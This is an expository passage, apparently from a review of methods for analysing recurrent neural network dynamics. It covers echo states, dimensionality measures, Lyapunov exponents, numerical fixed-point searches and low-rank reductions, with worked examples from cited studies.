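Ceni and colleagues proved that an example network of two neurons has at least two responses to every sequence of its two inputs. They found two regions of the plane that trajectories never leave and in which every step brings states closer together. Each region contains exactly one response. The regions were easy to find because the two neurons do not influence each other, which makes the Jacobian diagonal. The method still applies in higher dimensions, but the analyst has to find the regions.

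Ceni and colleagues trained the largest network in the study, which has 500 neurons, to copy one of two fluctuating signals to its output, depending on whether the last control pulse had meant "on" or "off". They then switched off the pulses and started the network from 100 random states. All 100 runs ended in one of two groups, corresponding to "on" and "off", so the network appears to have echo index 2. This explains how the network stores its context while its activity keeps changing. The two groups are the driven counterpart of the feeding circuit's two resting states.

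The 500-neuron experiment gives only an estimate, because random starts can miss a response. If a third response attracted 1% of the possible starting states, 100 random starts would miss it about 37% of the time. The two-neuron proof rules out additional responses within the regions it covers.

### The whole history counts

The echo index is also hard to interpret because a finite recording of the input cannot settle it. Ceni and colleagues proved that if every neuron receives some input, any input sequence can be kept unchanged for an arbitrarily long stretch and altered before and after it so that the network has echo index 1. For an agent in a short trial, the more relevant measure is how much the differences between starting states have shrunk by the time it must act. In Ashwin and Ceni's runs of 100 steps, that measure would have given a different answer from the index.

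This theory concerns how many responses a network has to a given input sequence. But the circle-catching agent's movements change what its rays detect, so two starting states of the network lead to different inputs, and there is no common input for which to count responses. The alternative is to analyse agent and world together as one system with fixed rules, which brings back the sixteen dimensions.

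When a network's input is given, mathematicians can treat the entire input sequence as part of the state and shift it by one place at each step. The combined system has fixed rules, but its state space has a point for every possible pairing of input history and network state. The pullback attractor becomes a family of sets, one for each input sequence. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) expresses the same dependence in its definition of echo states, which requires the whole past input to determine the present state uniquely.

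Even the feeding circuit's five inputs can form 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences of 20 steps. Five phase portraits were enough to explain that circuit because its task allows few of these sequences and its inputs change in a simple, repeated order.

Simple inputs may keep the problem small. Fadera (2025) proved in *On the dimension of pullback attractors in recurrent neural networks* that, under mild conditions, the dimension of all the pullback attractors taken together is no greater than the dimension of the set of input sequences. Dimension here measures how quickly the number of small boxes needed to cover a set grows as the boxes shrink, so it can be fractional. If the inputs come from a smooth system with three variables, the states of the driven network fill at most three dimensions, whether it has 30 neurons or 30,000. But if the inputs can be anything within some range and the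 network forgets its starting state, the states typically fill all of the network's dimensions.

Fadera tested both cases on small networks. He drove networks of 10, 20 and 30 units with signals from two chaotic systems of three variables, whose trajectories had estimated dimensions of 2.08 and 1.85. The networks' estimated dimensions exceeded the bound at most settings where the largest singular value of the weights was above one. He suggests that the networks may have lost the echo state property there, but the theorem does not assume that property, so its loss does not fully explain the mismatch. With varied periodic inputs, networks of 5, 10 and 15 units had estimated dimensions of about 4.4, 9.1 and 13.3, close to the maximum. If the result holds for larger networks, the variety of an agent's world limits the complexity of its network's activity more than the number of neurons does.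 An analyst who knows only that the dimension is low still does not know which responses exist or what separates them. Fadera's inputs, like those behind the echo index, also do not depend on what the network does.

Designing a driven network avoids some of these difficulties. *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks* (2026) starts from a chosen landscape with several minima, each serving as a memory, and calculates the input that tilts the landscape to make a selected minimum the lowest. In a numerical test, the network still switched correctly with noisy input, as long as the noise was smaller than the difference between the input patterns for different memories. The designer knows the landscape beforehand, but someone analyzing an evolved network has to find out whether it has one.

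## How much of a large network's dynamics can projections and summary numbers show?

An analyst can't draw the whole state space of a 1,000-neuron network, but can plot the states the network passes through when the agent is simulated. Each state has 1,000 coordinates, so the analyst looks for two or three axes along which the path makes sense. This worked for the circle-catching agent. For a larger network, it works only if the activity stays close to a few dimensions and the dimensions left out of the plot have little effect on behaviour.

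### Counting the dimensions that activity uses

Principal component analysis, which Beer used for one of his plots, subtracts each neuron's average from its activity and then finds the direction in state space along which the recorded states vary most. This direction is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones, and there are as many components as neurons. The components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, whose entry for neurons i and j measures how strongly they vary together. The eigenvalues are the variances along the components.

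The participation ratio turns the list of variances into one number:

(sum of variances)² / (sum of squared variances)

Variances of 6, 3 and 1 give 10²/(36 + 9 + 1) = 100/46, or about 2.2 dimensions. Three equal variances would give exactly 3, and a single non-zero variance would give 1. According to *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2025), the reason for this formula is that the ratio is close to D when activity varies about equally along D directions and very little along the rest.

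The ratio depends on how the analyst measures activity. Suppose three uncorrelated neurons have variances 6, 3 and 1. If the analyst doubles the third neuron's recorded values, its variance becomes 4 and the ratio rises to about 2.8. Using the neurons' outputs instead of their states also changes the result, unless the network is linear.

The participation ratio measures linear dimension, which is roughly the number of dimensions of the flat space that holds the activity. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a state on the activity's own curve or surface. For example, twenty neurons could all depend on one angle θ, with the first two following cos θ and sin θ, the next two cos 2θ and sin 2θ, and so on up to cos 10θ and sin 10θ. As θ goes round once, the state traces a closed curve, and θ alone fixes its position, so the intrinsic dimension is one. But the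 twenty neurons have equal variances and no two are correlated, so the participation ratio is 20, the highest possible, and principal component analysis would give no reason to prefer any pair of axes.

A similar mismatch occurs in the rat brain's grid cells, which fire when the animal is at regularly spaced places. Perich (2026) recounts in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?* that the activity of hundreds of these cells mostly occupies about six principal components. Within those six dimensions, the activity lies on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface on which two numbers fix a position. Theorists had predicted the torus before researchers found it with a method that can follow curved surfaces. Someone studying a newly evolved network would have no such prediction.

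### What a flat picture can hide

An orthogonal projection never increases the distance between two states, so states that are far apart in the plot are also far apart in the network. However, states that coincide in the plot may differ in every variable left out. If a system's rules don't change over time, its trajectories cannot cross, so trajectories that cross in the plot must differ in a variable the plot omits. Trajectories that merge in the plot are harder to interpret, because they may be converging on an attractor or passing each other at different values of an omitted variable.

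Projecting onto enough axes would solve this problem. *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017) uses a theorem about random projections to estimate how many axes are enough to preserve the distances between all states to within a fraction ε. This number grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, but it is proportional to 1/ε². For an error of 10%, 1/ε² is 100, and other factors multiply this, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a plot with three axes preserves the distances.

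The analyst also has to choose the axes. Beer's 16 variables gave 560 possible sets of three, and 1,000 variables give 166,167,000. At one plot per second without a break, it would take more than five years to see them all. Any weighted mixture of variables could also be an axis. Principal component analysis chooses axes automatically, but the result still depends on which trials the analyst includes and how they scale the variables.

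Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, which may have little to do with their effect on behaviour. Suppose three uncorrelated directions have variances 6, 3 and 1, and a motor output sums them with weights 0.1, 0.1 and 1. Each direction contributes its variance times its squared weight to the output's variance, so the contributions are 0.06, 0.03 and 1. The third direction has only a tenth of the network's variance but produces 92% of the output's.

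### Small directions with large effects

In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023) trained networks to produce a signal that rotated clockwise or anticlockwise, depending on a cue. How well the first two components could reconstruct the output depended on the size of the output weights at the start of training. With small initial weights, the reconstruction was almost perfect (R² = 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit). With large ones, the first two components reproduced almost none of the output (R² = 0.005), and a good fit took eight components.

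A plot of the second network's first two components would mislead an analyst about the basic mechanism, because the trajectories for the two cues rotate in the same direction even though the outputs rotate in opposite directions. Counting dimensions would not reveal the problem, because four components explain 90% of the variance in one network and five explain it in the other.

Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, tested the importance of components by interfering with them. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights to increase reward, to run along a virtual track, stop in a reward zone and continue to the end. A cue marked the zone on half of the trials. On the others, the agent had to work out its position from its speed, which varied randomly. The first two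 components formed a loop that followed the agent's position. Holding them at their values for positions at or just before the reward zone made the agent stop all along the track, so this simple projection did show activity that controls the behaviour.

But the behaviour also depended on components that the projection left out. In the agent that Hawes and Nolan studied most closely, the sixth component carries 4.1% of the variance. Holding it at zero reduced success on uncued trials by 93%, even though the network's activity stayed within its normal range. The agent needed its first 15 components to collect more than 99% of rewards, and more than 35 when the researchers changed the distribution of speeds. The third component seemed unimportant until the speeds changed, so an analyst who tests every component under ordinary conditions can still discard one that the agent needs under others.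 Hawes and Nolan found similar effects in agents with other architectures and random starting weights.

### Numbers in place of pictures

Lyapunov exponents describe a network's dynamics without requiring a choice of axes. The dynamics stretch a tiny ball of states around the network's present state in some directions and squeeze it in others, turning it into an ellipsoid. The exponents are the average exponential rates at which the ellipsoid's axes grow or shrink. A network of n neurons has n exponents, and the largest is positive if the network is chaotic.

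A program can calculate the Lyapunov exponents by following n tiny displacements from one trajectory and using the Jacobian to update them at each step. The displacements would all turn towards the fastest-growing direction if left alone, so the program regularly resets them to unit length and at right angles to one another. The logarithm of each displacement's growth between resets, averaged over time, gives one exponent. A stable fixed point has only negative exponents, and a stable limit cycle has one zero exponent and the rest negative.

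The exponents also give an estimate of the attractor's dimension. Take a system with four exponents, 0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.5. Their running totals are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.3. The total of the first k exponents is the growth rate of k-dimensional volumes, so three-dimensional volumes grow and four-dimensional ones shrink. The Kaplan–Yorke dimension is the point between three and four at which growth and shrinkage would balance:

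3 + 0.2/0.5 = 3.4

Kaplan and Yorke conjectured that the Kaplan–Yorke dimension equals a standard measure of how an attractor fills space at fine scales, and mathematicians have proved this in special cases. Smooth changes of variables do not affect the Lyapunov exponents or this dimension. If the loop through twenty axes were a stable limit cycle, its Kaplan–Yorke dimension would be 1, while its participation ratio is 20.

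Engelken (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, calculated all the Lyapunov exponents of chaotic random networks and found attractor dimensions much smaller than the number of neurons. Fluctuating input could drastically reduce the dimension. Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, derived the exponents for very large networks, and his results agreed closely with simulations of 4,096 neurons. In continuous time, the attractor dimension stays below about a tenth of the number of neurons even when the connections are strong. But it grows in proportion to network size, so a chaotic network of 1,000 neurons may have an attractor of several dozen dimensions, far too many to draw.

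The exponents also leave out much of what a phase portrait shows. The fourteen unconnected bistable neurons with b = −4 have 16,384 stable states and can store fourteen bits of memory. At each of those states, all fourteen exponents are about −0.83 and the attractor dimension is zero. Someone given only these numbers could not tell the network from one with a single resting state and no memory. The exponents describe the long-run average around one attractor, so they do not show how many others there are or which inputs move the network between them. They may also be uninformative about an agent whose trial ends before its network settles.

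Wang and Huang (2024), in *How high dimensional neural dynamics are confined in phase space*, summarized a random network's slow points, states where the network changes very little, with a curve showing how densely they lie at each distance from a typical fixed point. Just above the transition to chaos, the curve resembles a letter M with sharp edges and a flat middle, and with stronger connections it becomes an arch. Researchers can draw this curve for a network of any size, but it shows only distances, so it can't distinguish two slow points that lie equally far away in opposite directions.

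### Do networks that perform tasks move in few dimensions?

Gao and Ganguli (2015) make a good argument in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* that activity during a simple task has to be low-dimensional. If a task has few parameters and activity varies smoothly with them, only a limited number of distinct patterns can occur.

Gao and colleagues turned this into a theorem and tested it on monkeys reaching in eight directions. A reach lasts about 600 milliseconds, and in one monkey the activity took about 126 milliseconds to change appreciably. Activity was also similar for reaches less than about 1.82 radians apart, out of a full circle of 2π. The theorem says that the participation ratio of the activity, averaged over repeated trials, cannot exceed

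(2/π) × (600/126) × (2π/1.82) ≈ 10.5

For the first monkey, the measured value was 7.1, from 109 neurons. For the second, the bound was 8.6 and the measured value was 4.6, from 42 neurons. Leaving out a large share of the neurons made little difference.

The bound can't be calculated from the task alone, because it also depends on how smoothly activity varies. A network whose activity changes quickly could have a much higher bound on the same task. The theorem also doesn't cover activity that differs between repetitions, because averaging removes it. Manley, Demas and colleagues report in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling* that the dimension of cortical activity keeps growing as they record more neurons. Their finding is compatible with Gao and colleagues' result if the extra dimensions come from activity that averaging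 removes or that simple tasks don't use.

Low dimension isn't evidence of a simple mechanism. Gao and colleagues showed that a random smooth surface, with no other structure, reaches their bound. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, found that randomly connected networks, which perform no task, match the dimension of recordings from monkey motor cortex once the model accounts for the short recording time. A reach lasts only about ten times as long as activity takes to change, so many kinds of wiring would produce recordings with few dimensions. They recommend comparing how the directions of fluctuation change between conditions, which can reveal more about the wiring.

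An agent's trials are often short too, so a low participation ratio may only mean that the network had little time to move. Too few samples also make the estimate unreliable, so *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) uses 1,050 time steps to measure the participation ratio of 1,000 neurons. Even over long periods, standard chaotic random networks use far fewer dimensions than they have neurons. In *Dimension of activity in random neural networks* (2022), the participation ratio rises with connection strength but stays well below the number of neurons, however strong the connections become.

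Networks trained on simple tasks also tend to be low-dimensional when measured by variance. Examples include the four or five components in the rotation task and Hawes and Nolan's finding that two components held 66% of the variance when agents navigated a two-dimensional maze. None of these studies measured evolved networks. Beer's fourteen-neuron agent produced orderly bundles in a plot of three variables, but one plot of one agent is weak evidence about evolved networks in general.

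### Does selection favour tidy structure?

The evolutionary searches described so far score only behaviour, so they can't distinguish between two networks that behave identically. An evolved network could contain a hundred neurons that fluctuate constantly but don't influence the others. Removing them wouldn't change its score, but might make its participation ratio much lower. A simple task is a reason to expect low-dimensional activity in the neurons that control behaviour, provided their activity is smooth, but not to expect the important directions to have the largest variance. Among Schuessler and colleagues' networks, which solved the same tasks, the important directions had the largest variance in some but not in others, depending on the size of the output weights at the start of training.

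Selection may favour robustness, because a network that still works after mutation leaves more working descendants. Gao and Ganguli cite a study of the network that controls cell division in yeast. It found that, of the vast number of networks that could do the same job, only 3% were more robust.

Robust networks can still be hard to interpret. In Hawes and Nolan's agents, two strong patterns of connections tracked the agent's position, while many weak ones corrected errors caused by changes in speed. The weak patterns made the agents reliable at unfamiliar speeds, but a plot of the first two components shows only position. If evolution selects for robustness in a similar way, it may produce structure that projections tend to miss.

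## Can the fixed points of a large network be found without drawing its phase portrait?

Unlike the look of a projection, a network's fixed points do not depend on the axes an analyst chooses. Near most fixed points, the network behaves almost like a linear system, which a computer can analyze nearly as easily in a thousand dimensions as in two. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, therefore proposed to search for the fixed points numerically and use the Jacobians there to explain the network.

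### Turning the search into a minimisation

Running a network until it stops finds stable fixed points, and running its equations backwards finds repellors. Neither finds saddles, which often decide between one outcome and another. Sussillo and Barak solved this by giving every state x a number:

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

Here F(x) lists the rates of change of all the neurons, so q is half the squared speed of the state. q is zero at a fixed point of any kind and positive everywhere else. A program can start at any state and keep adjusting it to lower q until no small adjustment lowers q further.

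The program moves toward states where the network's speed is lower, even if the network itself would move the other way. Take the self-exciting neuron with b = −4, whose fixed points are at 0.17, 4 and 7.83. From 3.9, the neuron falls to 0.17, but the program moves up to the unstable point at 4 because the speed is lower there. If its steps are small, the program reaches the unstable point from anywhere between about 2.24 and 5.76.

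The full method has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on its task and record the states it passes through.
2. Choose a few hundred of these states, hold the input constant (often at zero), and minimise q from each.
3. Keep the end states where q is practically zero as fixed points and those where it is merely small as slow points, and remove duplicates.
4. Calculate the Jacobian at each remaining point, with its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

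Each eigenvector is a direction in state space, and its eigenvalue gives the growth rate of a small disturbance in that direction. If the eigenvalue is close to zero, the disturbance persists, so the network can use that direction as a memory. In Sussillo and Barak's examples, disturbances decay in nearly all directions, so only a few directions need explaining.

### A thousand neurons and three bits

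Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 neurons to remember three bits. Its three inputs are silent except for occasional pulses of +1 or −1. Each of its three outputs has to show the sign of the last pulse on its own input, regardless of the other two inputs, so the network needs 2³ = 8 memories.

From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight are stable, one for each memory. Sixteen are saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones. The other two have four unstable directions each, and Sussillo and Barak saw no obvious use for them.

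To find out what the saddles do, they chose one change of memory and gradually raised the input pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the trajectory passed closer to a saddle, until the state crossed over and settled at the new memory. The three-neuron feeding circuit changes its memory in the same way, but this network has 1,000 dimensions. If the memories are pictured as the corners of a cube, flipping one bit corresponds to moving along one of its 12 edges. Some pairs of memories have more than one saddle between them, which does not happen in networks designed to store patterns.

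Sussillo and Barak plotted these fixed points on three principal components, but only for display. They determined each point's stability from the full Jacobian, so the explanation does not depend on the plot's axes.

A list of 26 fixed points is short for a network of this size, given that the number in random networks rises sharply in the chaotic regime, as Wang and Huang also found. But the search began only from states the network visits during its task, so it found fixed points near those states and may have missed others elsewhere.

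### Points that are only slow

Sussillo and Barak also trained a network of 100 neurons to output the average of the last two pulses it had received. The pulses could take any value in a range, so the network had to store two continuous quantities. The trained network had a two-dimensional sheet of slow points with only two true fixed points, whereas a designer might build a plane of fixed points with one axis for each quantity. At every slow point, two eigenvalues were close to zero and activity decayed fast in the other 98 directions. The state drifts along the sheet over 1,000 seconds, but a trial lasts about 30, so the drift hardly matters.

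Adding small random numbers to all the recurrent weights made the drift faster but left the sheet in roughly the same place, and the network still worked with a small error. Mutations during evolution also disturb the weights. Almost any such change would break up a perfect plane of fixed points, but an approximate plane can get worse gradually.

To test the linear description, Sussillo and Barak replaced the network with a series of linear systems, at each moment using the one for the nearest of 2,000 slow points. The replacement stored each new pulse with a mean squared error of 0.0067. It was less accurate at moving the previous pulse into the second memory, with an error of 0.074.

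Slow points can also remain where a fixed point used to be. The self-exciting neuron loses its lower state at b ≈ −2.93. At b = −2.9, q has a local minimum at y ≈ 1.14, where y changes at a speed of 0.034. It takes about 25 time constants for y to rise from 0 to 4, compared with about 2.4 at b = −2. Listing only the fixed points would reveal the upper state but not the cause of the delay.

Sussillo and Barak called any local minimum of q above their tolerance a ghost. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) limits the term to slow points that are stable in every direction except the one along which the state creeps. These points attract nearby trajectories into a single slow channel that one variable can describe. Slow points that don't meet this definition attract in some of those directions and repel in others, so trajectories need not pass through them. An analyst therefore has to check the eigenvalues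 before treating a slow point as a bottleneck.

How small q must be also depends on the task, because the same drift may be harmless in one network and erase a memory in another. At q = 10⁻⁴, the state moves at about 0.014 per time constant, or 0.42 over 30 time constants.

### Holding the input still

The search needs a constant input, so it finds the fixed points of frozen-input portraits. This caused no trouble in the memory tasks, where the input is zero most of the time. In another of Sussillo and Barak's tasks, the size of a constant input set which of 51 frequencies a network of 200 neurons had to produce. They ran the search with each input and found a suitable fixed point every time. All 51 points had two unstable directions, in which the state spirals outwards, and the rate of rotation predicted by the eigenvalues agreed very well with the target frequency.

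Networks that read text are harder to analyze because their input changes with every word. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) describes a search that set the input to zero and started from 10,000 network states. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) also uses zero input, for networks that sort sentences into seven kinds of request. It counts any state with q below 10⁻⁸ as a fixed point, and reports both stable points and saddles with one or two unstable directions. These zero-input points describe what the networks would do if the words stopped coming. To measure a word's effect, the analyst adds a second matrix, the input Jacobian, which describes how much each input changes the state.

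These networks process language, but each only has to sort texts into a few categories. Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and wrote that it remained to be seen whether their technique would help with higher-dimensional problems.

### How far does a linear picture reach?

The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that a network near a fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation, but it does not give the size of the region where this holds. For the self-exciting neuron at its unstable point, the linear approximation predicts that a disturbance grows at a rate equal to its size. One unit away, the true rate is 0.85 instead of the predicted 1. Two units away, it is 1.05 instead of 2, and at 3.83 units it is zero because the neuron has reached a stable state.

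The theorem also excludes fixed points with an eigenvalue exactly on the border between growth and decay. Memory networks come close to this case because they store information along directions in which activity neither grows nor decays. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, mention the problem but write that it has not seemed to cause major trouble in practice.

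An analyst can check the approximation by comparing the linear part of the motion with the quadratic part, which the approximation omits. In the frequency task, the linear part was at least twice as large as the quadratic part on all 51 trajectories, even though the trajectories ran far from the fixed points.

### Following a curve to the next fixed point

Starting the search from many states gives no sign of how many points remain unfound. Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, take a more systematic approach. They choose a direction c and look for all the states whose velocity points along c, in either direction, or is zero. These states satisfy

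F(x) = αc

where α is an unknown number. With N neurons there are N equations and N + 1 unknowns, so the solutions normally form curves, which Katz and Reggia call a directional fiber. Every fixed point lies on the fiber, because a fixed point satisfies the equation with α = 0. A program can follow the fiber in small steps, much as a continuation program follows a fixed point while a parameter changes, and note each place where α passes through zero.

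In a two-neuron network, if c points along the second neuron's axis, the fiber is the first neuron's nullcline. Following the nullcline until the second neuron also stops changing leads to a fixed point.

The two-neuron case also shows how the method can miss points. Suppose the first neuron has a self-weight of 8 and b = −4.5, and receives a connection of weight 1 from the second. Its nullcline then has three separate pieces, because the curve from the first section, which rises, falls and rises again, passes through the available range of inputs three times. Each piece contains at least one fixed point, so a program that follows only one piece misses at least two. Another choice of c may connect the pieces, but the analyst can't know in advance whether it will.

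Katz and Reggia proved that, under mild conditions, each step of their program reaches the same point as following the curve exactly. The fixed points it finds are therefore trustworthy, but it may miss some. In one network of 64 neurons, the program found 694 fixed points that a conventional solver missed, and the solver found 476 that the program missed, so the network has at least 1,170.

In 2018, Golub and Sussillo released FixedPointFinder, a toolbox that made the minimisation method easier to use. It does not remove this uncertainty, since its results still depend on where the search begins.

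### Networks made of linear pieces

An exact search is possible if each neuron's output follows straight lines instead of a smooth curve. In *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues study networks that update in steps:

z(t) = A z(t − 1) + W max(z(t − 1), 0) + h

Here z lists the states of M units, the diagonal matrix A holds each unit's effect on itself, W holds the connections between units, and h is constant. The function max(z, 0) replaces negative states with zero. While the pattern of positive and negative states stays the same, the network is linear. This makes the network piecewise-linear, with 2ᴹ regions, one for each pattern of signs.

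To look for a fixed point in one region, an analyst solves that region's linear equations and checks whether the solution has the right signs. If it does not, the solution lies outside the region and is not a fixed point of the network. Eisenmann and colleagues call this a virtual fixed point. A cycle of k steps needs a sequence of k regions, so a network of M units has about 2ᴹᵏ sequences to check. With 20 units, that is about a million for fixed points and a trillion for cycles of two steps.

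Their search program, SCYFI, uses each failed solution to choose which region to search next. Suppose a network has a single unit, z, and each step multiplies z by 0.5 if it is negative or by −0.5 if it is positive, then adds 1. If the program starts in the negative region, it solves z = 0.5z + 1 and gets 2. This is positive, so the solution is virtual, and the program moves to the positive region. There it solves z = −0.5z + 1 and gets ⅔, which is positive and so a true fixed point. If the program keeps returning to virtual solutions, it restarts from random regions. It searches for cycles in the same way, which is an advantage over minimising q, because a network on a cycle never slows to a stop.

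In tests on two-unit networks, the number of sequences that SCYFI examined before finding a cycle grew roughly in proportion to the cycle's length, whereas the number in an exhaustive search would grow exponentially. Eisenmann and colleagues also built larger networks around one known fixed point. For reasonable choices of eigenvalues, the work needed to find that point grew polynomially with the number of units, or more slowly.

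The proven results are weaker. Eisenmann and colleagues proved that SCYFI finishes in at most linear time under certain conditions on the weights. One condition is ‖A‖ + ‖W‖ < 1, where each norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. But a network that meets this condition ends in the same state wherever it starts, as does an echo state network that passes the singular-value test, so running it would be enough to find its only fixed point.

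SCYFI will almost certainly find every fixed point if it starts from enough random regions, but the number of starts needed grows exponentially with the number of units. To be 99% sure of having started in a particular region, it needs about 4.8 million starts for 20 units and about 6 × 10³⁰ for 100. The fixed points it finds are exact, whereas minimisation gives only approximate ones, but in a large network an analyst still can't be sure of having found them all. SCYFI also can't analyse a CTRNN directly, because the logistic function isn't piecewise linear.

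### A bifurcation diagram along the path of training

Eisenmann and colleagues used SCYFI to study why training sometimes fails suddenly. Training usually follows the gradient, which measures how the network's error responds to small changes in its parameters. Eisenmann and colleagues proved that the gradient becomes infinite if a stable fixed point or cycle moves off to infinity while one of its eigenvalues approaches 1, and vanishes if the fixed point or cycle instead collides with the border between two regions.

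They then trained a network with 272 parameters to reproduce the electrical activity of a nerve cell from a rodent's cortex. The error fell for most of the training but jumped several times. They ran SCYFI on the network at successive stages around one jump and found a bifurcation of the first kind. The network reproduced the cell's activity fairly well just before the bifurcation, but at the bifurcation its state diverged to minus infinity. In the well-trained network, a stable cycle of 39 steps corresponded to the cell's spiking. The network has 2²⁰ linear regions, so there are about 10²³⁵ possible sequences of 39 regions.

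The resulting bifurcation diagram has one parameter axis, the stage of training. It covers only the settings the network passed through, so the analyst does not have to choose which of the 272 parameters to vary. An analyst could draw the same type of diagram for an evolved network by saving its ancestors, although a mutation changes many parameters at once and can jump over several bifurcations. The diagram would show how this network came to work, but not how networks with nearby parameter settings behave.

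### Connecting the points

A list of fixed points does not specify which one governs the network at a given moment. Analysts usually choose the nearest one in state space, but this is only a guess. Errors also build up when they run the linear approximations forward, so some analysts predict only one step at a time, starting each prediction from the network's true state.

Smith and colleagues deal with both problems by training a second system together with the network. At each step, an auxiliary network E takes the second system's state a(t − 1) and proposes a nearby point e. The second system then moves according to the main network's Jacobian at e:

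a(t) − e = J(e)(a(t − 1) − e) + B(e)(u(t) − u*)

J(e) is the Jacobian with respect to the state, B(e) is the Jacobian with respect to the input, u(t) is the input, and u* is a reference input, usually zero. Training rewards both systems for doing the task, the second system for staying close to the network, and E for producing points where the network's state barely changes. The second system has as many variables as the network, so its equations are simpler in form but no fewer, whereas the small fitted models in the next section have fewer equations.

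Smith and colleagues tested this on the three-bit task with networks of 100 units. The second system made much less error over whole trials than the usual method made in single steps. But the training also changed the network, which ended up with eight fixed points arranged differently from those of a network trained alone. The same thing happened even when they started with an already trained network. The method produces a network that is easier to explain, but it doesn't help explain the original one. On a second task, in which the network adds up one of two signals depending on a cue, the arrangement hardly changed.

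In the second task, one network does two jobs. Each cue creates its own line of slow points, and the network's state moves along that line as evidence accumulates. The two lines never exist together because each depends on its cue.

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo extended this idea to many tasks in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024). They trained single networks on 15 tasks and found that tasks with a common requirement used the same piece of dynamics, which they called a dynamical motif. For example, tasks that required remembering an angle shared one ring of fixed points. When neurons could have only positive outputs, groups of neurons carried particular motifs, and removing a group harmed the tasks that relied on it. If large networks generally reuse motifs, an analyst may have far fewer things to explain than there are tasks.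 But these tasks were built from a few shared requirements, which makes reuse likely.

### Could this work on an evolved agent?

None of these studies used an evolved network. The closest is *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020), which studies networks that steer a moving agent. The network receives its own last action as an input, and the agent never stays in one place, so no natural constant input exists. The researchers used the average of the four possible actions as the constant input and let the network settle. They could read the agent's position from the network's state at first, but less and less accurately after about 25 steps. The useful states were slow points, and the true fixed points reached by waiting longer were irrelevant.

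Sussillo and Barak's equations have essentially the same form as a CTRNN, so their search would work on an evolved agent without modification. An analyst could record the neurons' states and sensor inputs during trials, then search from each state with its input held fixed. This would avoid the projections that Beer had to choose by eye, and a computer could do it for hundreds of neurons. The search would find fixed points for each held input, and their eigenvalues would show how quickly the network approaches them. Comparing these rates with the speed of the inputs would show where the network lags behind its inputs, and this lag was essential to how the circle-catching agent worked.

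## Can a large recurrent network be replaced by a smaller model that explains it?

A fixed-point search describes a large network one neighbourhood at a time, and each local description has as many variables as the network has neurons. Another approach is to build a model that behaves like the network with only a few variables, and then explain that model. Researchers have mainly used low-rank networks, networks that are linear almost everywhere, linear operators and finite automata.

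A small model that matches a large network does not necessarily explain it, because the two can match in different ways. The model may produce the same outputs as the network, follow the same trajectories, or respond in the same way to an intervention such as silencing some neurons.

Suppose a neuron A sends the same signal to two identical neurons, B and C. In one network the motor neuron receives a connection only from B, and in another only from C. B and C always have the same activity, so the two networks have identical trajectories and can't be told apart from recordings of undisturbed activity. Yet silencing B stops the motor neuron in the first network and has no effect on it in the second.

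### Low-rank networks

Suppose each neuron i has two numbers, mᵢ and nᵢ, and the weight from neuron j to neuron i is mᵢnⱼ/N, where N is the number of neurons. This weight matrix is an outer product, so it has rank one. A matrix of rank R is a sum of R outer products. With 512 neurons, a full weight matrix has 262,144 independent entries, while a rank-one matrix is determined by 1,024 numbers.

With equal time constants and one input u, the rank-one network obeys

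dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + mᵢ · (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ φ(xⱼ) + Iᵢ u(t)

where φ is an S-shaped function such as tanh and Iᵢ is neuron i's input weight. The sum over j is the same for every neuron, so all neurons receive one shared signal, each scaled by its own mᵢ. Any part of the state that does not lie along m or I receives nothing and decays to zero. What remains is

xᵢ = κ mᵢ + v Iᵢ

and two variables describe the whole network:

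dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ φ(κmⱼ + vIⱼ), dv/dt = −v + u(t)

Take 1,000 neurons with no input and φ = tanh. Let mⱼ be +1 for half of them and −1 for the rest, and let nⱼ = 2mⱼ. Each term of the sum is then 2 tanh κ, whatever the sign of mⱼ, and the equation becomes

dκ/dt = −κ + 2 tanh κ

The equation for κ has stable states at κ ≈ ±1.915 and an unstable one at 0. Substituting y = 4 + 2κ turns it into the equation for the self-exciting neuron from the first section, with b = −4. The 1,000-neuron network therefore has the same phase portrait as that neuron once the rest of its initial state has decayed.

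A network of rank R with several inputs has one variable κ for each outer product and one variable v for each input. Low rank limits the number of variables but does not make the behaviour simple. Rank-R networks can approximate any dynamical system with R variables, so a rank-three network can be chaotic.

Evolved CTRNNs usually violate this derivation's assumption that all neurons share one time constant. Neurons with different time constants smooth the shared signal differently, so the state leaves the plane of m and I. Time constants don't move the fixed points, but describing the motion between them requires a separate κ for each distinct time constant.

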